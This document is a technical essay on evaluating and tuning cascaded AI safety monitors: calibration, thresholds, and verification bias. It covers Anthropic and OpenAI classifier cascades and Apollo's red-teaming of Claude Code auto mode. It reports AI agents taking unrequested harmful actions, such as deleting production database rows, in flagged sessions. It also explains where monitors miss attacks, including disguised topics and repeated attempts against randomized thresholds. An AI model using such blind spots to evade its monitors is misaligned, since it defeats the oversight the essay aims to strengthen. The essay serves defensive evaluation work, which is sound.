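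Stage two needs stage one's score because every escalated item has the same flag. The score is not enough if routing also depends on something else, such as the user's account history. If stage two is a language model, combining the two scores after it has produced its own, instead of putting stage one's score in its prompt, keeps stage one's score from biasing its judgment.

### Calibration within subgroups

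Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. The developer chooses a set of subgroups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Within each subgroup, apart from a small allowed fraction of items, those with a given score must have an average true probability within α of that score. The original purpose was fairness. A lender's predictions might be accurate on average for a community and still give its creditworthy members the same low score as everyone else in it.

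For a cascade, the escalated items can be one of the subgroups. The algorithm starts with any set of scores and looks for a subgroup and a score at which the prediction is wrong by more than the tolerance. It corrects those scores and repeats until it finds no more such errors. It must be able to tell from an item's data whether the item belongs to a subgroup. For the escalated set, it can do this by running stage one on the item.

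If stage two receives only one stream of escalated items, the method amounts to refitting on that stream. It is more useful when a monitor has several sources. For example, two streams reach OpenAI's reasoning monitor for GPT-6 Astra, and a score could be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on each. Making each stream a subgroup would rule this out.

The guarantee can require many more labelled examples when attacks are rare. With a tolerance of 0.01, a monitor could score every escalated exchange in the traffic example at zero and still pass, because only 0.36% of them are attacks. The tolerance α therefore has to be well below the prevalence of attacks for the guarantee to be useful. But the number of labelled examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows as 1/α^5.5, so reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies that number by about 300,000. The number also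 grows as the smallest subgroup shrinks, and a subgroup that makes up 2.2% of traffic, as the escalated exchanges do, multiplies it by about 300. These are worst-case bounds, and a developer who oversampled attacks might need far fewer labels. Even so, each additional subgroup leaves fewer of the few known attacks in each one.

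## Setting thresholds for the whole cascade

A cascade under an escalation rule has two thresholds, one that determines which items stage two examines and one that determines which of those the system flags. Developers can tune each stage alone on general traffic, tune stage two on the items stage one escalates, or tune both thresholds together against targets for the whole cascade. A target such as a 0.2% false positive rate produces a different system under each procedure, because it refers to a different set of harmless items.

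### One target, three procedures

So far, stage two in the traffic example has had a fixed threshold. To vary it, we assume that its scores for each kind of exchange are normally distributed, with the same spread for every kind, and that the original threshold gives the same flag rates as before. In the last row of the table, stage one is also more lenient, passing on 99.9% of blatant attacks, 75% of disguised ones, 85% of sensitive harmless exchanges and 5% of ordinary ones.

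| Tuning target | Traffic escalated | False positive rate on escalated items | End-to-end false positive rate | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage two: 0.2% on all traffic | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.061% | 71% |
| Stage two: 0.2% on escalated items | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.004% | 58% |
| Stage two: 0.2% end to end | 2.2% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 76% |
| Both stages: 0.2% end to end | 6.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 82% |

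Tuning stage two alone on general traffic keeps the cascade's false positive rate at or below 0.2% under an escalation rule, because the cascade can flag only what stage two would flag by itself. This protects users from excess false alarms, but the cascade produces less than a third of the false alarms it is allowed, and looser thresholds could catch more attacks. The 0.2% limit does not hold under a blocking rule, because two stages that each flag 0.2% of harmless items can together flag up to 0.4%. Neither rule guarantees much about recall. With stage recalls of 79% and 83%, an escalation cascade's recall could be anywhere from 63% to 79%.

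The second row shows an easy mistake for an operator to make. Stage two had a false positive rate of 0.2% in testing but 2.8% on escalated items, so the operator concludes that the monitor has become worse and tightens it until the rate is 0.2% again. The cascade then flags 566 fewer harmless exchanges in a million, but it also misses 13 of the 71 attacks it was catching, and the number of disguised attacks caught falls from 12 to about 4. The end-to-end false positive rate was already 0.061%, well below the target.

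Measuring stage two on escalated items is not itself a mistake, since it shows how many false alarms reviewers will face. But the target needs converting:

target on escalated items = end-to-end target / share of harmless items escalated.

Here that is 0.2% / 2.18%, or 9.2%, so the operator should have loosened stage two. The developer has to recalculate the converted target whenever the stage-one threshold changes.

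If a developer tunes only stage two, recall cannot exceed 79%, the share of attacks that stage one passes on. Tuning both stages removes this limit. With the more lenient first stage, recall reaches 82%, close to the 83% that stage two would achieve by screening everything, but stage two has to examine three times as many exchanges. The developer can see this tradeoff between catching six more attacks and tripling second-stage computation only by comparing whole cascades.

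### False positive targets and error costs

A threshold chosen to meet a false positive target depends on how harmless items score, so it has to move when the population of harmless items changes. A threshold can instead follow from the relative cost of the two kinds of error. If missing an attack is M times as costly as a false alarm, the system should flag an item when its probability p of being an attack satisfies

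p > 1 / (1 + M).

For M = 100, the cutoff is about 1%. The formula doesn't depend on prevalence or case mix, so the cutoff is the same for any population on which the probability is calibrated.

In the traffic example, when stage two flags an exchange at its original threshold, the chance that it is an attack is 4.0% in all traffic and 10.4% in escalated traffic. With M = 15, the cutoff is 6.3%, so the developer should act on a flag in escalated traffic but not in general traffic. The same rule leads to different decisions because escalation is itself evidence of an attack.

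The two kinds of threshold can move in opposite directions. In the two-score example, the raw score that flags 1% of harmless items rises from 2.33 on all traffic to about 3.2 on escalated items. If one item in 10,000 is an attack and M is 100, the cost-based cutoff, expressed as a raw score, falls slightly from 3.04 to 2.89.

The cost rule depends on calibrated scores, and guard models' raw scores often cannot serve as probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 scores of two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so a peak at 0.1 would imply a maximum F1 of about 0.2. If the guards did better than that, their raw scores underestimated the probability of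 harm.

Kramár and colleagues also weight errors by severity, but they apply the weights to error rates instead of individual items. They choose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates on several datasets, with a weight of 5 for the miss rate on a set of attacks, 2 for the false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Because the weights apply to rates, each one combines how serious an error is with how common that kind of item is. Weights chosen for general traffic therefore suit end-to-end rates, but would be wrong for rates measured behind a first stage that had raised sensitive exchanges from 2% to 55% of harmless items.

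The choice of weights can also decide which monitor looks best. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. Earlier in their work on the paper, Kramár and colleagues had given missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. That reversed the order, with the probe at 0.88%, Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. They raised the weight because miss rates were extremely high. The probe tuned to the lower weight missed 69.6% of attacks rewritten as narratives, compared with 42.5% at the higher weight.

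### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues tuned the stages of their first cascade separately, the first to a recall target on red-team attacks and the second to a flag rate on WildChat. The recall target determined the share of traffic escalated, which was about 10%.

In the production version, the first stage is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For each exchange that the probe escalates, the system calculates

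final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier,

where both scores are logits, another name for log-odds. For example, a probe score of 0.9 and a classifier score of 0.3, both expressed as probabilities, combine to about 0.70. Changing the probe's threshold changes which exchanges receive a combined score, but not what that score is.

Before building this version, the developers compared whole cascades on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. They varied the probe's threshold while holding every system to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, which is a form of joint tuning. One cascade was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which means it escalated only about 1% of exchanges. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen in production, the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

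The next table compares four systems. The last generation used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, while the exchange classifier is a single model that reads each response with its prompt. A vulnerability is a jailbreak that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

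| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities / red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and well measured, but they do not all come from the cascade design. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and a factor of 3 of that came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier.

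The evidence on robustness is much weaker. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The production cascade also refused about 40% more traffic than the first cascade, so a lower refusal threshold may explain part of its apparent advantage.

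Other conditions changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the refusal rates come from each system's first week in production. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties, and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples improved submissions, so the comparison may understate how robust the cascades are. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

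The refusal rates also suggest that tuning the second stage alone wasted little of its flagging allowance. Anthropic set both the exchange classifier and the first cascade's second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat. If the cascade's two stages had made unrelated decisions, escalating only 10% of traffic would have cut refusals to about a tenth of the exchange classifier's 0.038%. The actual rate was 0.036%, which suggests that the first stage escalated nearly everything the second would have refused. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers came from different models and some refusals were of real attacks.

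### Choosing two thresholds for a three-way rule

Under a three-way rule, the first stage alone has two thresholds. The simplest approach is a band of fixed width around a single cutoff. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs a text-pattern filter, then a small classifier, then a larger model. The small classifier decides any prompt that scores above 0.65 or below 0.35 and passes the rest to the larger model. Narrowing the band reduced calls to the larger model but let more attacks through. The paper recommends tuning the width for each task when a classifier's best cutoff is far from 0.5.

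Errors on one side of a symmetric band may be worse than errors on the other, so Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds separately. Their method starts with the large model judging every item. It then calculates how much the weighted error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring items itself, and how much if it blocked the highest-scoring ones. At each step, the probe takes over items from whichever end adds the least error per large-model call avoided. Continuing until the probe handles every item gives the lowest error the method can achieve for each number of calls.

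Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some items that the large model gets wrong. This is how a cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past the point where the cascade did best, sending more items to Flash made the results worse. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

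Meeting an exact budget may require the system to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a request until it gets through. The point with the lowest error needs no randomization.

The published results come from varying the thresholds and plotting the outcome on the test data. Kramár and colleagues consider this harmless because they vary only one parameter, although each cascade has two thresholds. They report the share of items sent to Flash at the best point as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix, so the exact saving is less certain than the general finding that a small share is enough.

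The risk of overfitting grows with the number of thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied three at once in steps of 0.01: a lower and an upper threshold for prompts, and a third for reviewing responses. The best combination modestly improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and needed fewer second-stage calls. But it was chosen from about half a million combinations and evaluated on the same dataset used to choose it. Many neighbouring settings also performed well, which makes it less likely that the result was pure luck. As a preliminary check, the study also chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest.

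### Escalating the most uncertain items

A cascade can send a fixed share of each batch to the second stage instead of using fixed thresholds. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this on probes that detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone intends harm. They rank a batch by probe score, send the k% closest to the median to a language model, and average its score with the probe's. They use the median because the probes are imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 is not the point of greatest uncertainty.

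The cascades usually outperformed either part alone. A cascade that ran a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of items did as well as running that model on all of them. However, no cascade outperformed the strongest model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

These results depend on test sets in which half of the items are high-stakes. The median score then tends to fall between the two classes, where a probe is most likely to be wrong. When attacks are rare, the median item is harmless. In the two-score example, sending the middle 10% of items to stage two would forward fewer than 0.5% of attacks, while sending the top 10% would forward 89%. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend their routing rule for deployment, where they expect a high-stakes label to trigger further checks, not to be the final verdict.

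For that purpose, they consider a false positive rate of 20% to 40% reasonable in a first stage. At a 1% rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. But under an escalation rule, a 20% to 40% rate would send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to stage two, several times the share that Anthropic's probe escalates.

### Escalating where a second opinion helps

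Uncertainty is also an imperfect reason to escalate, because the second monitor may be just as likely to get an uncertain item wrong. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the method that Pona and colleagues propose, instead predicts how much the second opinion would help. For an item x whose true label is y, the value of escalating is

v = P₂(y | x) − P₁(y | x),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the probe and the larger model give to the correct label. A positive value means that replacing the probe's score with the larger model's would move the result towards the truth. The true label is unknown in use, so a second probe learns to predict v from the guarded model's activations. The system escalates an item when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

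In one example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe confidently gave the conversation a low score, so ranking by uncertainty placed it only 100th of 128 items for escalation. The value probe escalated it, and the larger model correctly scored it at nearly 1.

Pona and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical method for controlling error rates from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). To keep second-stage calls within a budget, the developer first fixes the budget, a list of candidate thresholds, and an acceptable probability of exceeding the budget, here 10%. On one part of the held-out data, the developer then estimates each candidate's escalation rate and performance, and discards any candidate that another beats on both.

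The developer tests the candidates on a separate part of the data, assuming that each one exceeds the budget unless there is enough evidence that it doesn't. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of observing so few escalations if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Testing starts with the candidate that escalates least and stops at the first one with a p-value above 10%. The developer can use any candidate that passed, and chooses the one with the best estimated performance.

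The fixed order matters because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% error allowance among all the candidates. Stopping at the first failure lets each test use the full 10%, provided that the developer chose the order without looking at the test data. The guarantee requires a margin below the budget. With about 555 test items, as in this study, a candidate passes for a budget of 35% only if it escalates no more than about 32% of them.

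At a 35% budget, with Gemma 3 27B as a strong second monitor, the method improved AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points over McKenzie and colleagues' rule. Ranking each batch by predicted value, without a calibrated threshold, improved AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8, so nearly all of the gain came from predicting value.

The method also worked when the second monitor, Llama 3.2 1B, was worse overall than the probe. At the same budget, the method gained 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. With a larger budget, it still escalated only about 35% of items, because further calls did not help. The batch rule always uses its whole quota, so with a budget of 80% it sent 80% of items to the weaker monitor.

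This form of routing creates its own strong selection effect. The weak monitor's average value across all items was negative in each of the four datasets (−0.10 to −0.29), but on the items that the method sent to it, the average was positive in all four (0.06 to 0.23). A developer who evaluated the weak monitor only on those items would wrongly conclude that it was better than the probe.

### What the guarantee covers

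The method can also guarantee a target accuracy while minimizing calls to the second monitor. Pona and colleagues tested this with a target of 80% over 500 random splits of the data. The threshold their method selected missed the target in 5.6% of trials, within the permitted 10%. Choosing a threshold that met the target on the calibration data, without the guarantee, missed it in 43.6%. The guarantee raised the share of items sent to the second monitor from 21% to 45%, and in a third of trials the method found no threshold it could certify.

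All of these guarantees assume that the calibration items and the items in use are independent draws from the same population. Pona and colleagues used McKenzie and colleagues' balanced data, and calibrating on balanced data would break this assumption for most live traffic. For example, a threshold that escalates 10% of high-stakes items and 60% of the rest meets a 35% budget on balanced data, but would escalate nearly 60% of traffic where high-stakes items are rare.

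Accuracy is also the wrong target when attacks are rare. In the traffic example, a system that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. A safety cascade needs separate guarantees for recall and the false positive rate, and the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues can provide them. Each candidate can be a pair of thresholds, and it passes only if its largest p-value is low enough, so that the data support every target.

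They demonstrate this on an image system with the same structure as a cascade. Its first threshold rejects images unlike the training data, and its second determines which labels the system proposes for the rest. One target is to reject no more than 5% of ordinary images. The other is a conditional rate: the proposed labels must include the correct one for 99% of the images that pass the first threshold. With 8,000 calibration images, the method met both targets together at the promised 90% reliability.

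The amount of data needed to set a safety cascade's thresholds depends heavily on how many pairs of thresholds the developer tests. To show with 90% confidence that one pair achieves a recall of at least 90% and an end-to-end false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the developer needs at least 22 attacks and about 2,300 harmless items, and the cascade must classify all of them correctly. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 pairs, the minimum rises to 110 attacks and about 11,500 harmless items. The developer can avoid most of this increase by testing the pairs in an order learned from separate data.

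## What an evaluation cannot see

To guarantee a cascade's recall, a developer needs labeled attacks, including ones the cascade misses. In live use, most labels come from reviewers, who mainly check items that a monitor has flagged. This causes an error called verification bias. If the developer counts unreviewed items as harmless, the total leaves out any attacks among them, and the recall estimate is too high.

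In the traffic example, the escalation rule sorts the million exchanges into three groups.

| | Exchanges | Attacks | Exchanges per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by stage two | 681 | 70.8 | 10 |
| Escalated, then cleared by stage two | 21,197 | 8.6 | 2,500 |
| Cleared by stage one | 978,122 | 20.6 | 47,500 |

Reviewers who read only the 681 flagged exchanges would know of no missed attacks, so the cascade's recall would appear to be 100%. The false positive rate would hardly change, because counting the 29 missed attacks as harmless adds only 29 to the 999,900 harmless exchanges. If the reviewers read everything that stage one escalated, they would measure stage two's conditional recall of 89%, not the cascade's recall of 71%.

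### Correcting for what reviewers checked

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires checking at least some of the items that tested negative. Elie and Coste's study of cervical smears can illustrate it, because all 1,320 women who came for routine screening had the reference examination, whatever their smear showed. Suppose a cheaper study had examined every woman with a positive smear but only a tenth of the others, chosen at random. The published rates imply roughly these results:

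| Smear | Women | Examined | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 121 | 121 | 46 | 46 |
| Negative | 1,199 | 120 | 2 | 20 |

Among the women examined, the smear detected 46 of 48 cases, a recall of 96%. Its false positive rate also looks far too high, at 39%, because the study examined few of the healthy women with negative smears. Begg and Greenes's method scales the counts for each smear result up to the total number of women who had that result. The 2 cases among the 120 examined women with negative smears become 20 among all 1,199. Recall falls to 46 of 66, or 70%, and the false positive rate falls to 6%, both of which match the full study.

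For a monitor that flags a share q of all items, the same calculation is

recall = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b),

where a is the share of attacks among the flagged items that reviewers checked, and b is the share among the unflagged items they checked.

The correction assumes that, among items with the same test result, whether an item is checked does not depend on its true state. Suppose doctors had instead examined 120 smear-negative women who had symptoms, and this group included 10 of the 20 missed cases. Scaling up would then give 100 missed cases instead of 20, and a recall of 32%. Missed attacks on an AI service are often discovered because a user complains or something breaks, so they are likewise unrepresentative of unflagged traffic.

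Even a random sample gives an uncertain estimate when it contains few cases. If the 120 women had happened to include one case instead of two, the corrected recall would have been 82%, and with four cases it would have been 53%.

In a cascade, reviewers must sample at random within each group of exchanges that got the same results from both stages. If they sampled only the exchanges that stage two cleared, and the developer scaled the result up to all unflagged traffic, the developer would estimate 405 missed attacks instead of 29, and a recall of 15% instead of 71%. Reviewers therefore need a separate sample from each of the three groups in the traffic table. In the largest group, they would have to read an average of 47,500 exchanges to find one attack.

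### A second cancer test after a negative first one

Cancer screening provides an example of verification bias combined with a cascade's selection effects. Ringham and colleagues based their model on a trial by Lehman and colleagues, in which 969 women with cancer in one breast and a normal mammogram of the other had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The trial reported a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 12% for MRI.

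In the model, doctors take a biopsy only after a positive test, and the biopsy is always right. They follow women with two negative results for a set period and then assume they are healthy. During that period, one woman in ten chooses a procedure such as a preventive mastectomy, which reveals any cancer. In the model, 1% of women have cancer. Mammography has a recall of 69% and MRI 86%, and 9% of cancers test negative on both.

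Of every 1,000 cancers, mammography misses 310. MRI then finds 220 of these and misses 90. Elective procedures reveal 9 of the 90, and the study counts the women with the other 81 as healthy. It therefore reports that MRI found 220 of 229 cancers, or 96%. MRI's actual recall on the cancers mammography missed is 220 of 310, or 71%.

Ringham and colleagues put the inflation at 12%, because they compare the 96% with MRI's stand-alone recall of 86%. If MRI had been the only test, the study would have reported 860 of 874 known cancers, or 98%, an inflation of 14%. They attribute most of the bias in such a trial to incomplete verification, and little to giving MRI after mammography, because the two inflation figures are close.

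That conclusion understates the effect of the sequence, because two large errors partly cancel. MRI's recall falls from 86% to 71% when it is given only the cancers that mammography missed, but the reported figure rises to 96% because most of the cancers that both tests miss are never discovered. If follow-up revealed about 40% of those cancers, the reported figure would be 86%, matching the stand-alone rate by coincidence. With complete follow-up, it would be 71%. Ringham and colleagues also find that the effect of the sequence dominates once follow-up reveals enough cancers.

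The false positive rate is distorted much less. At 1% prevalence there are 99,000 healthy women for every 1,000 with cancer, so counting 81 missed cases as healthy makes almost no difference. In the model, healthy women whose mammogram was a false alarm also get an MRI, so mammography does not change the mix of healthy women who get one.

The trial followed the "test if negative" design, but the model's parameters also imply what would happen under an escalation rule. The 690 cancers found by mammography would go on to MRI, which would detect 640 of them.

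| Cancers counted | MRI's recall |
|---|---|
| All cancers | 86% |
| Cancers that mammography missed | 71% |
| Cancers that mammography missed and the study knows about | 96% |
| Cancers that mammography found | 93% |

Ringham and colleagues warn against comparing conditional estimates with stand-alone ones, because the two describe different groups of patients. A hospital that wants to replace mammography with MRI needs MRI's stand-alone recall, 86%, while one that wants to add MRI after a normal mammogram needs its recall among those patients, 71%. A rival test with a stand-alone recall of 90% would look worse than MRI, whose reported recall is 96%, even though it would find more cancers than MRI when each test is used alone.

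Many cases can go undiscovered in practice. Ringham and colleagues cite a trial of digital mammography in which 81 of 335 cancers went undetected by both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up. The investigators found these cancers only because they had planned a further follow-up period. Without it, they would have known of 254 cancers, and a test that detected half of all 335 would have appeared to detect 66%.

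### Comparing monitors with one monitor's labels

Verification bias can make the worse of two tests look better. If doctors in the model took biopsies only after a positive mammogram, they would know of 690 cancers. Mammography would appear to have a recall of 100% and MRI 93%, although MRI finds many more cancers. A developer who shadow-scores a new monitor, but takes labels only from items the current one flagged, has the same problem. The new monitor can match the current one's apparent recall but not exceed it.

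Doing a biopsy when either test is positive reduces the problem but does not remove it. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, modelled such a trial with normally distributed scores on both tests. Incomplete verification typically inflated recall strongly and lowered specificity slightly. The bias could differ between the two tests, and under some conditions the worse test had the higher apparent AUROC. The size of the bias depended on the correlation between the two scores among people with the disease, the share of missed cases that later produced symptoms, and the score that triggered a biopsy.

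### Two tiers with two test sets

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports test results for both tiers of the agent's biology safeguards, but the two tests measured different things.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect biology-related content | Detect dangerous biology content |
| Test items | Representative of production traffic | Chosen to be difficult |
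| Labels | Synthetic | From biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, 80%, is not the recall of the whole system. The 96.0% covers all biology content, not just attacks. The 83.8% comes from a hand-built collection, and it would be a conditional rate only if the items in that collection had already passed the topic classifier. The card does not say that they had.

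The published figures are consistent with very different levels of recall for the whole system. If attackers often disguised their topic, the classifier might forward only half of the dangerous requests to the reasoning monitor. If the monitor caught 84% of those, the system's recall would be 42%. If attackers rarely hid the topic and most attacks were easier to catch than the test items, the classifier might forward 99% of dangerous requests and the monitor might catch 97% of those, for a recall of 96%. The system also scans user messages, tool calls and final outputs separately, so it may have several chances to stop one attack.

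The labels used to test the topic classifier add further uncertainty. If an automated labeller misses the same disguised biology question as the classifier, it labels the question as unrelated to biology, and the classifier's failure to flag it is scored as correct.

### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI's difficult test set for the reasoning monitor includes jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research. Such a set is useful for checking whether developers have fixed known weaknesses, but not for fairly comparing the new version with the old one.

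In the cancer example, mammography has a recall of zero by construction on the 310 cancers it missed, while MRI has a recall of 71%. On the 140 cancers that MRI missed, MRI's recall is zero and mammography's is 36%. Each test looks better when the two are compared only on the other's misses. Similarly, a new monitor can score well on its predecessor's misses even if it misses attacks that the predecessor caught, because those attacks are not in the set.

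The bias also depends on how similar the monitors are. Suppose two candidates each miss 20% of all attacks. One misses mostly the same attacks as the old monitor, while the other's misses are unrelated to the old monitor's. The second candidate would catch 80% of the attacks the old monitor misses, and the first would catch far fewer. This difference would matter if the new monitor ran behind the old one, but not if it replaced it.

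A fairer test of an updated classifier also includes attacks that the old version caught. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test Claude Code's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

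The miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. Starting from 12%, catching half of the old misses would lower the miss rate by 6 percentage points, and missing 2% of the attacks caught before would raise it by nearly 2. A test limited to old misses would have shown only the improvement. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% applies to these attacks, which Apollo designed to find weaknesses, and is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic.

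### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar pair of monitors for cybersecurity. The topic classifier's recall was above 90%, but the card doesn't report its precision. On another set of earlier misses and borderline cases, the reasoning monitor had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's responses.

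These precisions are much lower than the 64.7% for biology, but precision depends on the proportion of violations in the test set. A precision of 24.1% with a recall of 88.8% is possible only if violations made up no more than about 26% of the responses tested, because a higher proportion would imply a false positive rate above 100%. The biology set may have contained a much larger share of violations.

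Red-teaming found more misses, but a miss rate cannot be calculated from them because the card does not give the number of violations the monitor blocked during the same search. Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for violations that the cybersecurity monitor failed to block, and expert labellers confirmed 132. OpenAI describes these examples as an adversarial test set for the monitor, so a later version's score on them will again measure performance only on violations that an earlier version missed.

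Measuring success per attempt can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In about 10 hours of manual testing, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak with a success rate of 77.8% when allowed 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%. The safeguards would then stop more than 99% of individual attempts, even though an attacker who could make 200 would usually get through.

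OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the same two cybersecurity tiers but gives no accuracy figures for them. In its GPT-5.6 material, OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. This figure measures the volume of blocks, which could rise because the monitors catch a larger share of attacks, because there are more attacks, or because the monitors also block more harmless work. On the same traffic, better recall alone could explain a tenfold rise only if the old safeguards caught at most a tenth of the harmful activity.

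For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the two tiers together and reported their end-to-end performance, which is an improvement because nobody has to combine rates from different populations. The test set contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production traffic, conversations from the company's investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in production. Because the set is deliberately difficult, the result does not measure the system's recall on live attacks. The set also cannot represent a real attack that nobody has noticed, unless a synthetic example happens to resemble it.

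### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code includes a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database.

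Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions manually contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the manual rate was also higher at every other severity level it tested.

The comparison does not establish that serious harm is rarer in auto mode overall. For each mode,

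rate of serious harm over all sessions = qh / r,

where q is the share of sessions flagged, h is the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, and r is the pipeline's recall on sessions with serious harm. Anthropic publishes only h.

If the pipeline flagged 1% of sessions in each mode, it would find serious harm in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. If it flagged 3% of auto-mode sessions and still 1% of manual sessions, the auto-mode figure would rise to 72. The pipeline would find serious harm in a larger share of auto-mode sessions than manual sessions whenever it flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often.

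The flagging rates could easily differ. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to be flagged. If an attempted action can trigger a flag even when auto mode blocks it, flagged auto-mode sessions will include many in which no harm occurred. That would lower the 2.4% without any change in the number of harmful sessions. This effect could be large, because at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action.

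The pipeline's recall matters as much as its flagging rate. The pipeline could flag 1% of sessions in both modes but catch 80% of the seriously harmful manual sessions and 30% of the seriously harmful auto-mode sessions. The estimated totals of seriously harmful sessions would then be about 79 per 100,000 in manual mode and 80 per 100,000 in auto mode, and the apparent advantage of auto mode would disappear. The comparison provides no evidence that recall differs this much, but it cannot rule out such a difference because it includes no sample of unflagged sessions.

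Even if every session were labelled, the two groups might not be comparable. Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can reach severity 7. The number of flagged sessions is also unpublished. With 100 in each group, the percentages would mean about 6 sessions versus 2, which could be chance, but with several thousand in each group they would be strong evidence of a difference among flagged sessions.

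To estimate the overall rates, Anthropic would need the flagging rate in each mode and a random sample of each mode's unflagged sessions, graded on the same scale. It could then apply Begg and Greenes's correction and compare sessions of similar length and purpose. It would need about 47,000 unflagged sessions per mode to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1% among them from one of 0.05%. A model could grade that many, but if it wrongly reported serious harm in 0.5% of harmless sessions, false alarms would outnumber real cases by at least five to one.

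Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids the problem of missing labels, because the organizers inserted every dangerous command themselves. This makes it better evidence for auto mode than the comparison of flagged sessions, although it covers only the kinds of command the organizers chose.

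## How fraud detection recovers the missing labels

Payment companies and lenders also have gaps in their records, because their decisions determine which outcomes they learn. A company that blocks a payment never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Among the payments it allows, investigators check a few suspicious ones within days. For the rest, the company has to wait for chargebacks (reversals of payments that cardholders dispute), which can take weeks or months to arrive.

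*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system, a cascade with two of the routing rules. Simple tests first block clearly fraudulent payments and authorize the rest, as under a blocking rule. A classifier then scores the authorized payments and escalates the riskiest to investigators, who call the cardholders.

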